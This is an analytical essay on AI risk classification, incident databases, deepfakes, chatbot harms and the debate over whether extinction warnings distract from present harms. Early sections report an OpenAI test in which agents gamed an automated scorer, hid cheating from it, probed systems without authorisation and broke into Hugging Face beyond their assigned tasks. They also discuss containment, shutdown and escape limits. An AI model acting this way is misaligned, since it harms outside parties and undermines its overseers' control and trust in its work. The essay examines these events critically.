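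Definitions also determine what companies must report. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require companies to report only loss-of-control scenarios "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a structured test, so the reporting requirement might not have covered it.

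### A warning, a security failure or publicity

In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the breach a "warning shot" against making models smarter. Some of the evidence supports treating it as a warning. OpenAI found that the model mainly responsible had cheated and probed the company's systems without authorisation more often as training went on, partly because training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. The company had not intended this and did not notice it in time. Similar incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute make the breach harder to dismiss as a single accident.

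Other evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long running times and messages between agents. By its own measurements, the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a small rate can still matter. If agents attacked infrastructure in one of every ten very hard tasks, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1,000 attacks per million such tasks. The reduction also doesn't apply to tests that a company deliberately runs without those protections.

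The breach is not enough evidence for Soares's conclusion about smarter models. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop after recognising that its target was real, though the company warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning rates". More capable models can therefore behave better, even as their mistakes become more dangerous.

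Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame OpenAI in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the company set a fixed goal, left no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so the system "did exactly what it was built to do". In their view, the UN panel presented a familiar failure of design and oversight as a technical mystery. In *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, the policy researcher Anselm Küsters similarly attributes the risk to how much freedom people gave the model rather than to the model itself.

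The timeline strongly supports their criticism of the company. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, decided in June that a test could continue despite suspicious activity, and resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over internal software. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The UN panel also says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so it agrees with its critics more than their article's title suggests.

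Poor security made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but it doesn't fully explain why the agents attempted it. The investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a posting of the investigation on the forum LessWrong. Agents in the same tests could make different choices, so the environment alone did not determine the result. The investigators and other researchers also told Axios that better security would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

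This disagreement is partly about words. Tucker and colleagues object to descriptions of agents "lying" or making "sacrifices", because a model's written reasoning is text that its training made plausible, not a record of human-like intentions. Their caution about motives is sound, but a model can be misaligned without having a mind or malice, as long as it has a goal that its developers did not intend. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, not skill at fooling a scorer. A company can be at fault for training a misaligned system and then failing to contain it.

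Tucker and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that holding companies liable does not require accepting a contested claim about extinction. The UN panel had already said that liability for advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company to cover. Causation is unusually clear in the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents did it, and a large company can probably pay for the damage. The panel's objection applies much better to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it.

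A more suspicious reading is that OpenAI benefits from making its technology look frightening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in the ABC News article that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to raise money. Thickstun argued that investors take the company's stories about danger as evidence that its technology is powerful.

This may explain some of OpenAI's wording, such as its reference to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but it doesn't explain the event itself. Hugging Face detected the attack and made it public four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later published embarrassing details about the warnings it had missed. A company looking for publicity would have had little reason to wait, but Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months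 without disclosing it.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security damage. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They wrote that any removal important to their conclusions is marked in the text. Their findings are therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to judge how well the company responded.

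### One event under four schemes

The breach fits all four of the main classification schemes, but it fits none of them neatly.

| Scheme | Best place | Other possible places | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park themes | Loss of control | Unpredictable advances in capability; misuse | The misuse theme covered cybersecurity, but nobody meant to attack Hugging Face |
| MIT causal classification | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | Human, if an author blames OpenAI's decisions | One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a pre-release model |
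| MIT domain classification | AI pursuing its own goals | Dangerous capabilities; multi-agent risks; cyberattacks | Coders have to choose one subdomain |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malfunctions, under loss of control | Misuse, under cyberattacks | One section is about severe scenarios and the other about human attackers |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control | Cyberattacks | The Code is about large-scale risks, and this breach was small |

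The MIT causal classification reproduces the dispute over blame because its coders follow each author's wording. The UN panel stated that agents knowingly violated safety instructions, so coders would classify the breach as AI-caused and intentional. OpenAI called its models' actions "unintended", so coders could classify the same event as unintentional. Tucker and colleagues blame the people who built and deployed the system, so coders would classify it as human-caused. One event would then appear under three different causes in a count of entries.

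The breach is easier to classify by timing. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The rest came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so "pre-deployment" is the better label. This is unusual for the repository, where most risks arise after deployment. It also exposes a gap in rules that focus on a model's release, because an unreleased model harmed outsiders.

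The International AI Safety Report puts cyberattacks under misuse, so an official who read only that section to learn how AI contributes to cyberattacks could miss attacks that begin by accident. The EU list handles the overlap better because a company that signs the Code must assess both cyberattacks and loss of control. Recording the breach under both categories would be a problem only if someone added the categories' totals together.

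The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label news reports about AI harms. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the breach as an "AI incident" caused by a malfunction, with economic and reputational harm to business. These labels mostly match the International AI Safety Report's classes. The monitor also labels the breach a disruption of critical infrastructure, which seems too strong for a few days of unauthorised access to a site that hosts AI models. The OECD says the monitor's labels do not represent its official views.

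If an agency needs a single category, loss of control is the best choice, because this breach, unlike an ordinary hack, had no human attacker. A record with separate entries for cause, failures and harm would be more useful. It could list the cause as AI agents in a company's test, the failures as training, containment and response, and the harm as unauthorised access and stolen data. Security staff, AI researchers and lawyers could then each find the part they need.

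### How far the breach was from an existential risk

The agents had access to one company's systems for about three days, and the known harm was to businesses and their data. An existential catastrophe would require AI systems to have much more ambitious goals, a way to survive attempts to shut them down, and a means of causing harm on a scale that people could neither stop nor reverse.

The agents' goals were narrow but went beyond a single test score. Some deliberately ended their own runs, risking failure, to gather information for the others. According to Greenblatt, agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The difference matters because an AI system trying to keep power would have to deceive or overcome its human overseers. Later models with different goals could still use these agents' methods to do that.

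OpenAI also kept the ability to switch the models off. By 23 July it had reports that all use of the research model and closely related models had stopped. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The delay shows that a company can lose track of what is running on its computers even when it has full authority over them, though nothing suggests that this version had hidden itself.

Anthropic's cases suggest practical limits on what models could do on their own. None of the models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money to pay for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one. Bengio and colleagues had also reported that models could not reliably complete the steps needed to spread without help. The identities that agents invented in the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that some of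 these limits are weakening.

The breach therefore supports some parts of the argument for existential risk more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues based their warning about power-seeking AI partly on the premise that imperfectly controlled agents are easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and OpenAI's experience is good evidence for that. They also expected some of these agents to seek power over humans. The agents in July sought access to computers to pass a test, which is weak evidence for that. Agents hiding from staff who were trying to shut them down would be much stronger evidence.

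## Harms to people and society that are already recorded

The Hugging Face breach mainly harmed businesses. Many other recorded AI harms happen to individuals, such as a father who hears a copy of his daughter's voice and pays a scammer, or a student whose classmate posts a fake nude picture of her. Three public databases collect such cases. The databases are good evidence that these harms happen, but much weaker evidence of how common each one is. In some cases people still dispute whether AI was the cause.

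### How cases get into the databases

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI. The collection began with a set of links and a series of Google searches. A research assistant checked the first three pages of results for each search. Anyone can now submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies. The organisation calls the contents "public incidents" because companies know of others that the press never reports.

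The OECD's monitor is automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on events connected with AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

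MIT's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model classifies each case by cause, type of risk and severity, using the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

| Database | How cases get in | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports and editors review them | Entries numbered up to 1,828 by mid-November 2026 |
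| OECD monitor | Software scans the news and language models sort it | About 19,660 incidents and hazards by 5 December 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model codes reports from the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents |

The OECD's total includes warnings about possible future harms as well as harms that have occurred, so the full figure does not measure present harm alone. On 5 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards a speech by the head of MI6 about catastrophic AI risks and a warning from the investor Jaan Tallinn that AI could cause human extinction.

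Some of the labels are also questionable. The monitor recorded a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police stopped the 81-year-old target from losing money. It recorded a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin as a hazard, although investors had already lost money. The monitor attributed the fall to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's encryption, and listed it twice under different titles.

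The AI Incident Database gives a clearer picture of what people report. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
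| Sexual deepfakes and abuse of intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Few incidents in a larger set of 988, which software has sorted into MIT's domains, involve the risks that dominate company safety frameworks. The AI Incident Database lists 283 of them under misuse, of which 193 are fraud, 84 are disinformation or surveillance, and six are cyberattacks and weapons. Another 261 are failures of AI systems. Of these, 253 are ordinary unreliability, and the other eight cover everything else in that domain, including AI that pursues its own goals. The frameworks therefore offer little protection against the harms people report most. Companies may still have chosen the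 right risks, since their thresholds are meant for rare disasters.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

A database entry is a case that somebody noticed, reported and had time to process. Atherton became interested in fake videos during an election in Kosovo and then searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur.

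Delays in recording incidents also distort the count. One entry added in 2026 concerns a woman whom Maryland police wrongly arrested in June 2021, allegedly after relying on a facial recognition match. Before that entry was added, a chart of incidents by year would have shown one too few for 2021.

Each entry also counts once, however many people were affected. One entry covers a man in India who lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam, and another covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly cheated more than 20,000 people.

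The number of recorded AI incidents is rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and a monthly peak of 435 in the OECD's monitor. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose 50% year over year. But the OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. If ten times as many people use a product and five times as many are harmed, the average risk per user has halved even though the total harm has grown. The databases do not record how many people use each product, so they cannot show whether a rise in incidents comes from wider use or from a more dangerous product.

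Coding the incidents adds more uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently coded ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team used the same ten incidents to adjust Claude Opus 4.6's instructions, the model agreed with the reviewers' final labels at least as well as the reviewers had first agreed with each other, though their initial agreement on severity was low.

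### Sexual deepfakes and the EU ban

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Sexual deepfakes are among the clearest present harms, because there is usually little doubt about what the tool did or who appears in the picture. Recent cases in the AI Incident Database involve fake nude images of pupils in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois, and a New Jersey man accused of publishing hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. In September 2026, according to the OECD, authorities in New York shut down 12 websites that showed about 1,200 people, including celebrities and politicians, without their consent.

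Nobody knows how many victims there are. Bengio and colleagues describe the harm as well documented but say that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. The UN panel estimates that there are 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries, while the databases gained only 12 entries in three months. Many victims never learn that a picture exists, and those who do may not want a journalist to write about it.

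The EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the US, prosecutors have charged people under the Take It Down Act with publishing such pictures, but a prosecution comes after the victim has suffered. The EU ban acts earlier, since removing an app may prevent the picture from being made.

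The ban should work best against people who act on impulse, such as teenagers who would use a free app but wouldn't search for an alternative. It will do less to stop determined offenders, who can run image generators on their own computers. General-purpose chatbots are also a problem because they need reliable safeguards on each request, whereas an app that exists only to undress people is easy to identify. Users of the social network X reportedly asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unredact" photographs of women and children from the Jeffrey Epstein files, and it generated images in response.

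It is too early to judge the results of the ban. Reports could rise over the next year even if the ban is working, because victims may be more willing to come forward once the law protects them. Running the same anonymous survey in schools before and after the ban would be a better test.

### Deaths and dependence linked to chatbots

Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over suicides and other harm. The deaths are well established, but their causes are often uncertain. Recent entries contain different kinds of allegations, each of which would need different evidence.

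| Allegation | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encouraged self-harm or reinforced a delusion | Parents in Lebanon say ChatGPT reinforced the suicidal thinking of their 15-year-old son | The full conversations, and the person's health and circumstances beforehand |
| The company failed to step in | OpenAI allegedly did not intervene in conversations that preceded the suicide of a web developer in Montreal | What the company could detect, and whether a referral to a person would probably have helped |
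| A chatbot helped someone plan violence | ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University | Whether it gave help that the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere |

The Lebanese case comes from the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* and the other two from Atherton's list. The editors qualify such titles with "allegedly" or "reportedly", but those qualifications are lost when someone counts the entries and reports the total as a number of harms.

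When someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, the timing alone is weak evidence that the conversation caused the death, because so many people use chatbots. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. At roughly the worldwide suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have told a chatbot about their distress.

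The same arithmetic shows why the lawsuits can't be dismissed. If chatbots raised that rate by 1%, about 630 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the change in national statistics. Chatbots might also lower the rate by persuading people to seek help. The transcripts matter because they show the replies a model gave to a vulnerable person, and a company can be at fault for a dangerous reply even if nobody can prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

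Research has established that chatbots produce harmful replies and encourage attachment. Stanford HAI describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2025, not the group behind the biology trial) analysed over 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had shared online. The harms they found included verbal abuse, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. They also describe "algorithmic compliance", in which people go along with harmful behaviour because they trust or rely on the chatbot. Because users chose which excerpts to post, the study shows what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

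Kaffee and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 368 prompts from people seeking companionship. The models reinforced the bond, for example by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, more often than they set limits on it with responses such as suggesting that the user talk to a person. This makes dependence plausible, but the study didn't measure how many people become dependent or whether they end up worse off. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, and the chatbot may then relieve the loneliness or deepen it. To find out which, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without access for many months.

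Stanford HAI points out that most AI safety frameworks were built to detect false statements and toxic outputs, so they miss harms that develop over a long relationship in which each message may be acceptable on its own.

### Wrong and discriminatory decisions

An automated decision can lead to a lawsuit or a news story only if somebody discovers that software was involved. Atherton's list includes an allegation that Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. If that is true, most of the applicants would not have known to complain, but victims of fraud usually find out when their money is gone. This difference alone could make discrimination look rarer than it is.

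The known mistakes often involve people as well as software. The woman in Maryland is one example. In another, Florida police reportedly arrested a commercial crab fisherman in 2024 after a false facial recognition match. A match is only a lead, and officers have to decide whether it justifies an arrest. Better software would help, and so would a rule requiring police to have other evidence before they act on a match.

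In another disputed case, Meta allegedly used an AI-assisted process that disproportionately selected employees on protected leave for redundancy. Suppose 10% of all staff lost their jobs but 20% of those on leave did. That would be good evidence of unequal treatment, but it would not show that AI caused it, because managers without AI might have made the same or worse choices.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that unfair discrimination has made up a shrinking share of the incidents in its domain since 2020, while the share of toxic content has grown. A share can shrink without the number of incidents falling. If a database had 30 discrimination cases and 30 toxic content cases in one year, then 30 and 90 a few years later, discrimination would fall from half of the total to a quarter even though the number of discrimination cases stayed the same.

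Outside tests don't provide the missing information. Stanford HAI found that leading developers rarely publish results on shared fairness tests, and that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness do not exist. The record-keeping duties that the EU has postponed would have provided some of the missing information. Most of these systems are narrow tools rather than frontier AI, so their faults would not show up in tests of the newest chatbots.

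### Jobs

Incident databases are close to useless for tracking harm to employment. MIT's tracker has never recorded more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in a year. When a company stops hiring junior staff, there is no incident to report, because nobody knows who would have got the jobs.

Researchers use employment records to measure AI's effect on jobs. The findings that Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel cite seem to conflict. They show no overall effect on employment nationally, but a relative fall of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI.

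Both results can be true. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce and their employment falls by 15%, national employment falls by only 0.3%. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a fall that small, and the total might not fall at all if some of these workers find jobs elsewhere. The loss would still matter to the affected workers, and perhaps later to employers who have trained too few experienced staff.

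The cause is harder to establish than the decline. Higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring could also have reduced demand for junior programmers and office workers. Layoff announcements don't settle the question, since a company may prefer to credit AI rather than admit that sales are weak. A more convincing test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether junior hiring fell at each firm only after it adopted AI.

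PACE (2026), the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, reached a similar view in a draft resolution of 8 September, which describes AI's effect on employment as difficult to assess and likely to be mixed. Job losses from AI are therefore hard to classify as either speculative or present harms. They may well be happening already, but the evidence for them is less direct than the evidence that AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

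### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that these everyday harms, which people usually contrast with existential risk, could lead to an existential catastrophe. On the conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", such a catastrophe comes from a sudden and overwhelming event, typically the actions of a superintelligent AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, wrote that it must be "the decisive moment of human history". On the "accumulative" view, many smaller harms, of the kind usually classed as ethical or social, build up until they pass critical thresholds.

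With some examples added, the argument has four steps:

1. AI causes many harms that are individually far from existential, such as fraud, fake videos, unfair decisions and lost jobs.
2. The harms make one another worse. Fake videos make real ones easier to deny, for example, and people who have been cheated or lost work trust officials less.
3. The damage builds up faster than courts, banks, the press and governments can repair it, and they become less able to cope with emergencies.
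4. A shock arrives, such as a financial crisis or a cyberattack on power grids. Healthy institutions would have contained it, but the weakened ones cannot, and society collapses without recovering.

This would explain how AI could be an "existential threat" to democracy, as participants at Bletchley Park claimed. If this is right, preventing fraud or discrimination also reduces existential risk, and the usual division between present and speculative concerns is partly mistaken.

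The first step is well supported, and there are some signs of the second. In March 2026 Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister as a deepfake, during rumours about whether he was still alive. A company law tribunal in India reportedly relied on AI-invented precedents. In both cases AI damaged a way people find out what is true. But these are single episodes, and neither shows that trust in news or courts has fallen as a result.

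The third step depends on how quickly institutions repair damage. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and the institutions repair 20% of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 units, where repair equals new harm. If the country can withstand 80 units, it is safe indefinitely, even though the harm continues. Now suppose the damage weakens the institutions, so that they repair only 10% a year. The damage then rises from 50 units towards 100, passing 80 in the ninth year.

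Showing accumulation therefore requires evidence that harm is outpacing repair or slowing it, since a growing list of incidents fits both versions. Researchers could measure, for instance, how long banks take to stop a new type of scam, how long courts take to correct false citations, and how quickly public trust recovers after an election with many deepfakes. The argument would be stronger if these times kept getting longer, especially where AI had harmed people more, and weaker if they held steady or fell. A general fall in trust would be weak evidence, because trust in many institutions was declining before people used these tools.

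The databases also include examples of people and institutions adapting to these harms. The Taiwanese bank staff recognised AI-generated images and stopped a payment. Legislators banned nudification apps, and American courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI made up. These responses have been slow and incomplete. Lawyers were still filing invented citations in 2026, including at the prominent firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The opposing lawyers spotted that firm's errors and the firm apologised to the court, which suggests that the legal system can still correct some of these mistakes.

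The fourth step is the weakest. Countries have recovered from wars, famines and the breakdown of their governments, so a collapse would be permanent only if something else prevented recovery. A government might emerge from the crisis with AI surveillance so effective that nobody could ever remove that government from power. Or the same AI systems might fail everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected country to help the others. Both scenarios are conceivable, but they are as speculative as a takeover by superintelligent AI. The accumulative argument starts with much better evidence than the decisive one, but that evidence supports only its early steps.

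## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

Kasirzadeh's argument implies that work on everyday harms and work on existential risk need not compete. In 2023, many people in the public debate assumed that they did. After two prominent warnings about advanced AI, critics replied that talk of extinction was taking attention or resources away from harms AI was already causing. People were still making this distraction claim in autumn 2026. It is partly empirical, but researchers have directly tested only some of it.

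### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

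The first work the letter cited was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of large language models. The nickname reflects the view that these models repeat patterns of words without understanding them. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called the risks it described hypothetical and said it ignored actual harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate, and a say for the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and those traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

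Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the Future of Life Institute's letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". In the letter, the institute asked whether machines should be allowed to flood people with propaganda and take all the jobs. It also proposed watermarks for synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues supported, and liability for harm caused by AI. But it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

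Their criticism applies better to the letter's main demand. A pause on training more powerful systems would have left every existing system in use, so it would not have helped anyone those systems were already harming. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege "that some of us don't have".

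### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

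The sentence gives no date, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Although it names only extinction, its organisers did not ask anyone to neglect present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the damage that AI was already doing. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people were already discussing a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks but found it difficult to raise the most severe ones.

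A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It also argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to executives who signed and went on building larger models. It is a weaker challenge to the academics who signed, because a danger can be years away and still require preparation now.

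### Nature's editorial and a reply from Cambridge

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in the scientific journal Nature in June, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. It also argues that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out.

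Price and Connelly (2023), both of whom had led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, replied in *Nature and the Machines* that people can worry about two things at once. Their main argument was that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and they suggested that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. In their view, nobody had come close to showing the risk was that low, and *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to do so.

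This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but it doesn't answer the charge of distraction. Price and Connelly's rule helps people decide which dangers deserve some attention, but not how much each should get. If a government has ten officials working on AI, it still has to decide how many should work on extinction and how many on discrimination.

Nature's claim that doomsday talk helps technology companies is also hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. It suggests the simpler explanation is ChatGPT, which attracted both investors and worried scientists. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, but its explanation is plausible.

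Companies also had interests on both sides. According to the Center for AI Safety, no leaders from Meta signed the extinction statement, and Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, later argued that current problems deserved full attention. A company facing strict rules on powerful future models may benefit from calling extinction risk a distraction just as much as another company benefits from warning about it.

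### Harris's question

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She first described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger millions, and said such threats were "without question" profound. She then turned to an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked similar questions about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction.

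Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. She did not claim that one group of risks was crowding out the other. Her question is a useful reminder that a harm can ruin someone's life without affecting anyone else, but it helps less with setting priorities, because a car crash or an eviction can also be existential in this sense.

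The disagreement was also partly about which technology to discuss. Her examples, an insurer's algorithm and a facial recognition system, are usually narrow tools, so they would probably have fallen outside a meeting about frontier AI even if nobody there had mentioned extinction.

In an open letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), campaign groups commended Harris for saying in her speech that the harms "are happening right now". According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit were not on its guest list and met at the British Library instead. This fits Nature's complaint about who takes part in the conversation, although the guest list alone can't show that they were left out because of worries about extinction.

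### Four claims in one

People who call extinction warnings a distraction may mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the warnings are said to displace | How it would happen | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about fraud or bias | Experiments that give different warnings to different people |
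| Media coverage | Editors run stories about extinction in place of stories about present harms | Counts of stories over time, across outlets that covered the warnings more and less |
| Research effort | Researchers and research money move from present harms to future ones | Records of grants, hiring and changes of subject |
| Law and funding | Legislators, officials and donors act on future risks and neglect present ones | Bills, budgets and enforcement records, with documents that explain the decisions |

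One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, voters might stay just as worried about biased hiring while, after meeting the heads of AI companies, a minister moves staff to work on the risk of biological weapons.

Each claim also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings, which is hard to estimate because ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI at about the same time. Suppose a newspaper ran 10 stories a month about AI bias before the extinction statement and 15 afterwards. If the excitement over ChatGPT would have produced 25 a month without the warnings, then the warnings reduced coverage by 10 stories a month, even though the total rose. If it would have produced only 12, they added three.

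### Whether the warnings change what people worry about

The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

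Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of reading the catastrophic headlines. The June experiment, the largest with 4,800 people, repeated measurements from the earlier two.

| What participants rated | First measurement | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
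| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 in February | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

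The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously and, if anything, slightly increased their belief that AI could cause present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim, and the June experiment did not reproduce that fall. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter. Participants in the June experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

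These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much less relevant to the other three versions of the claim, because participants rated each risk separately and could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a front page has limited space and a ministry has a limited budget. The first two experiments also included rankings, which are closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's test of the distraction claim relies on the separate ratings.

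The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines in one sitting and could not reproduce the effect of months of coverage. By 2024, even participants who read no headlines in the experiment had lived through a year of public warnings. If those warnings had already reduced concern about present harms in all four groups, comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

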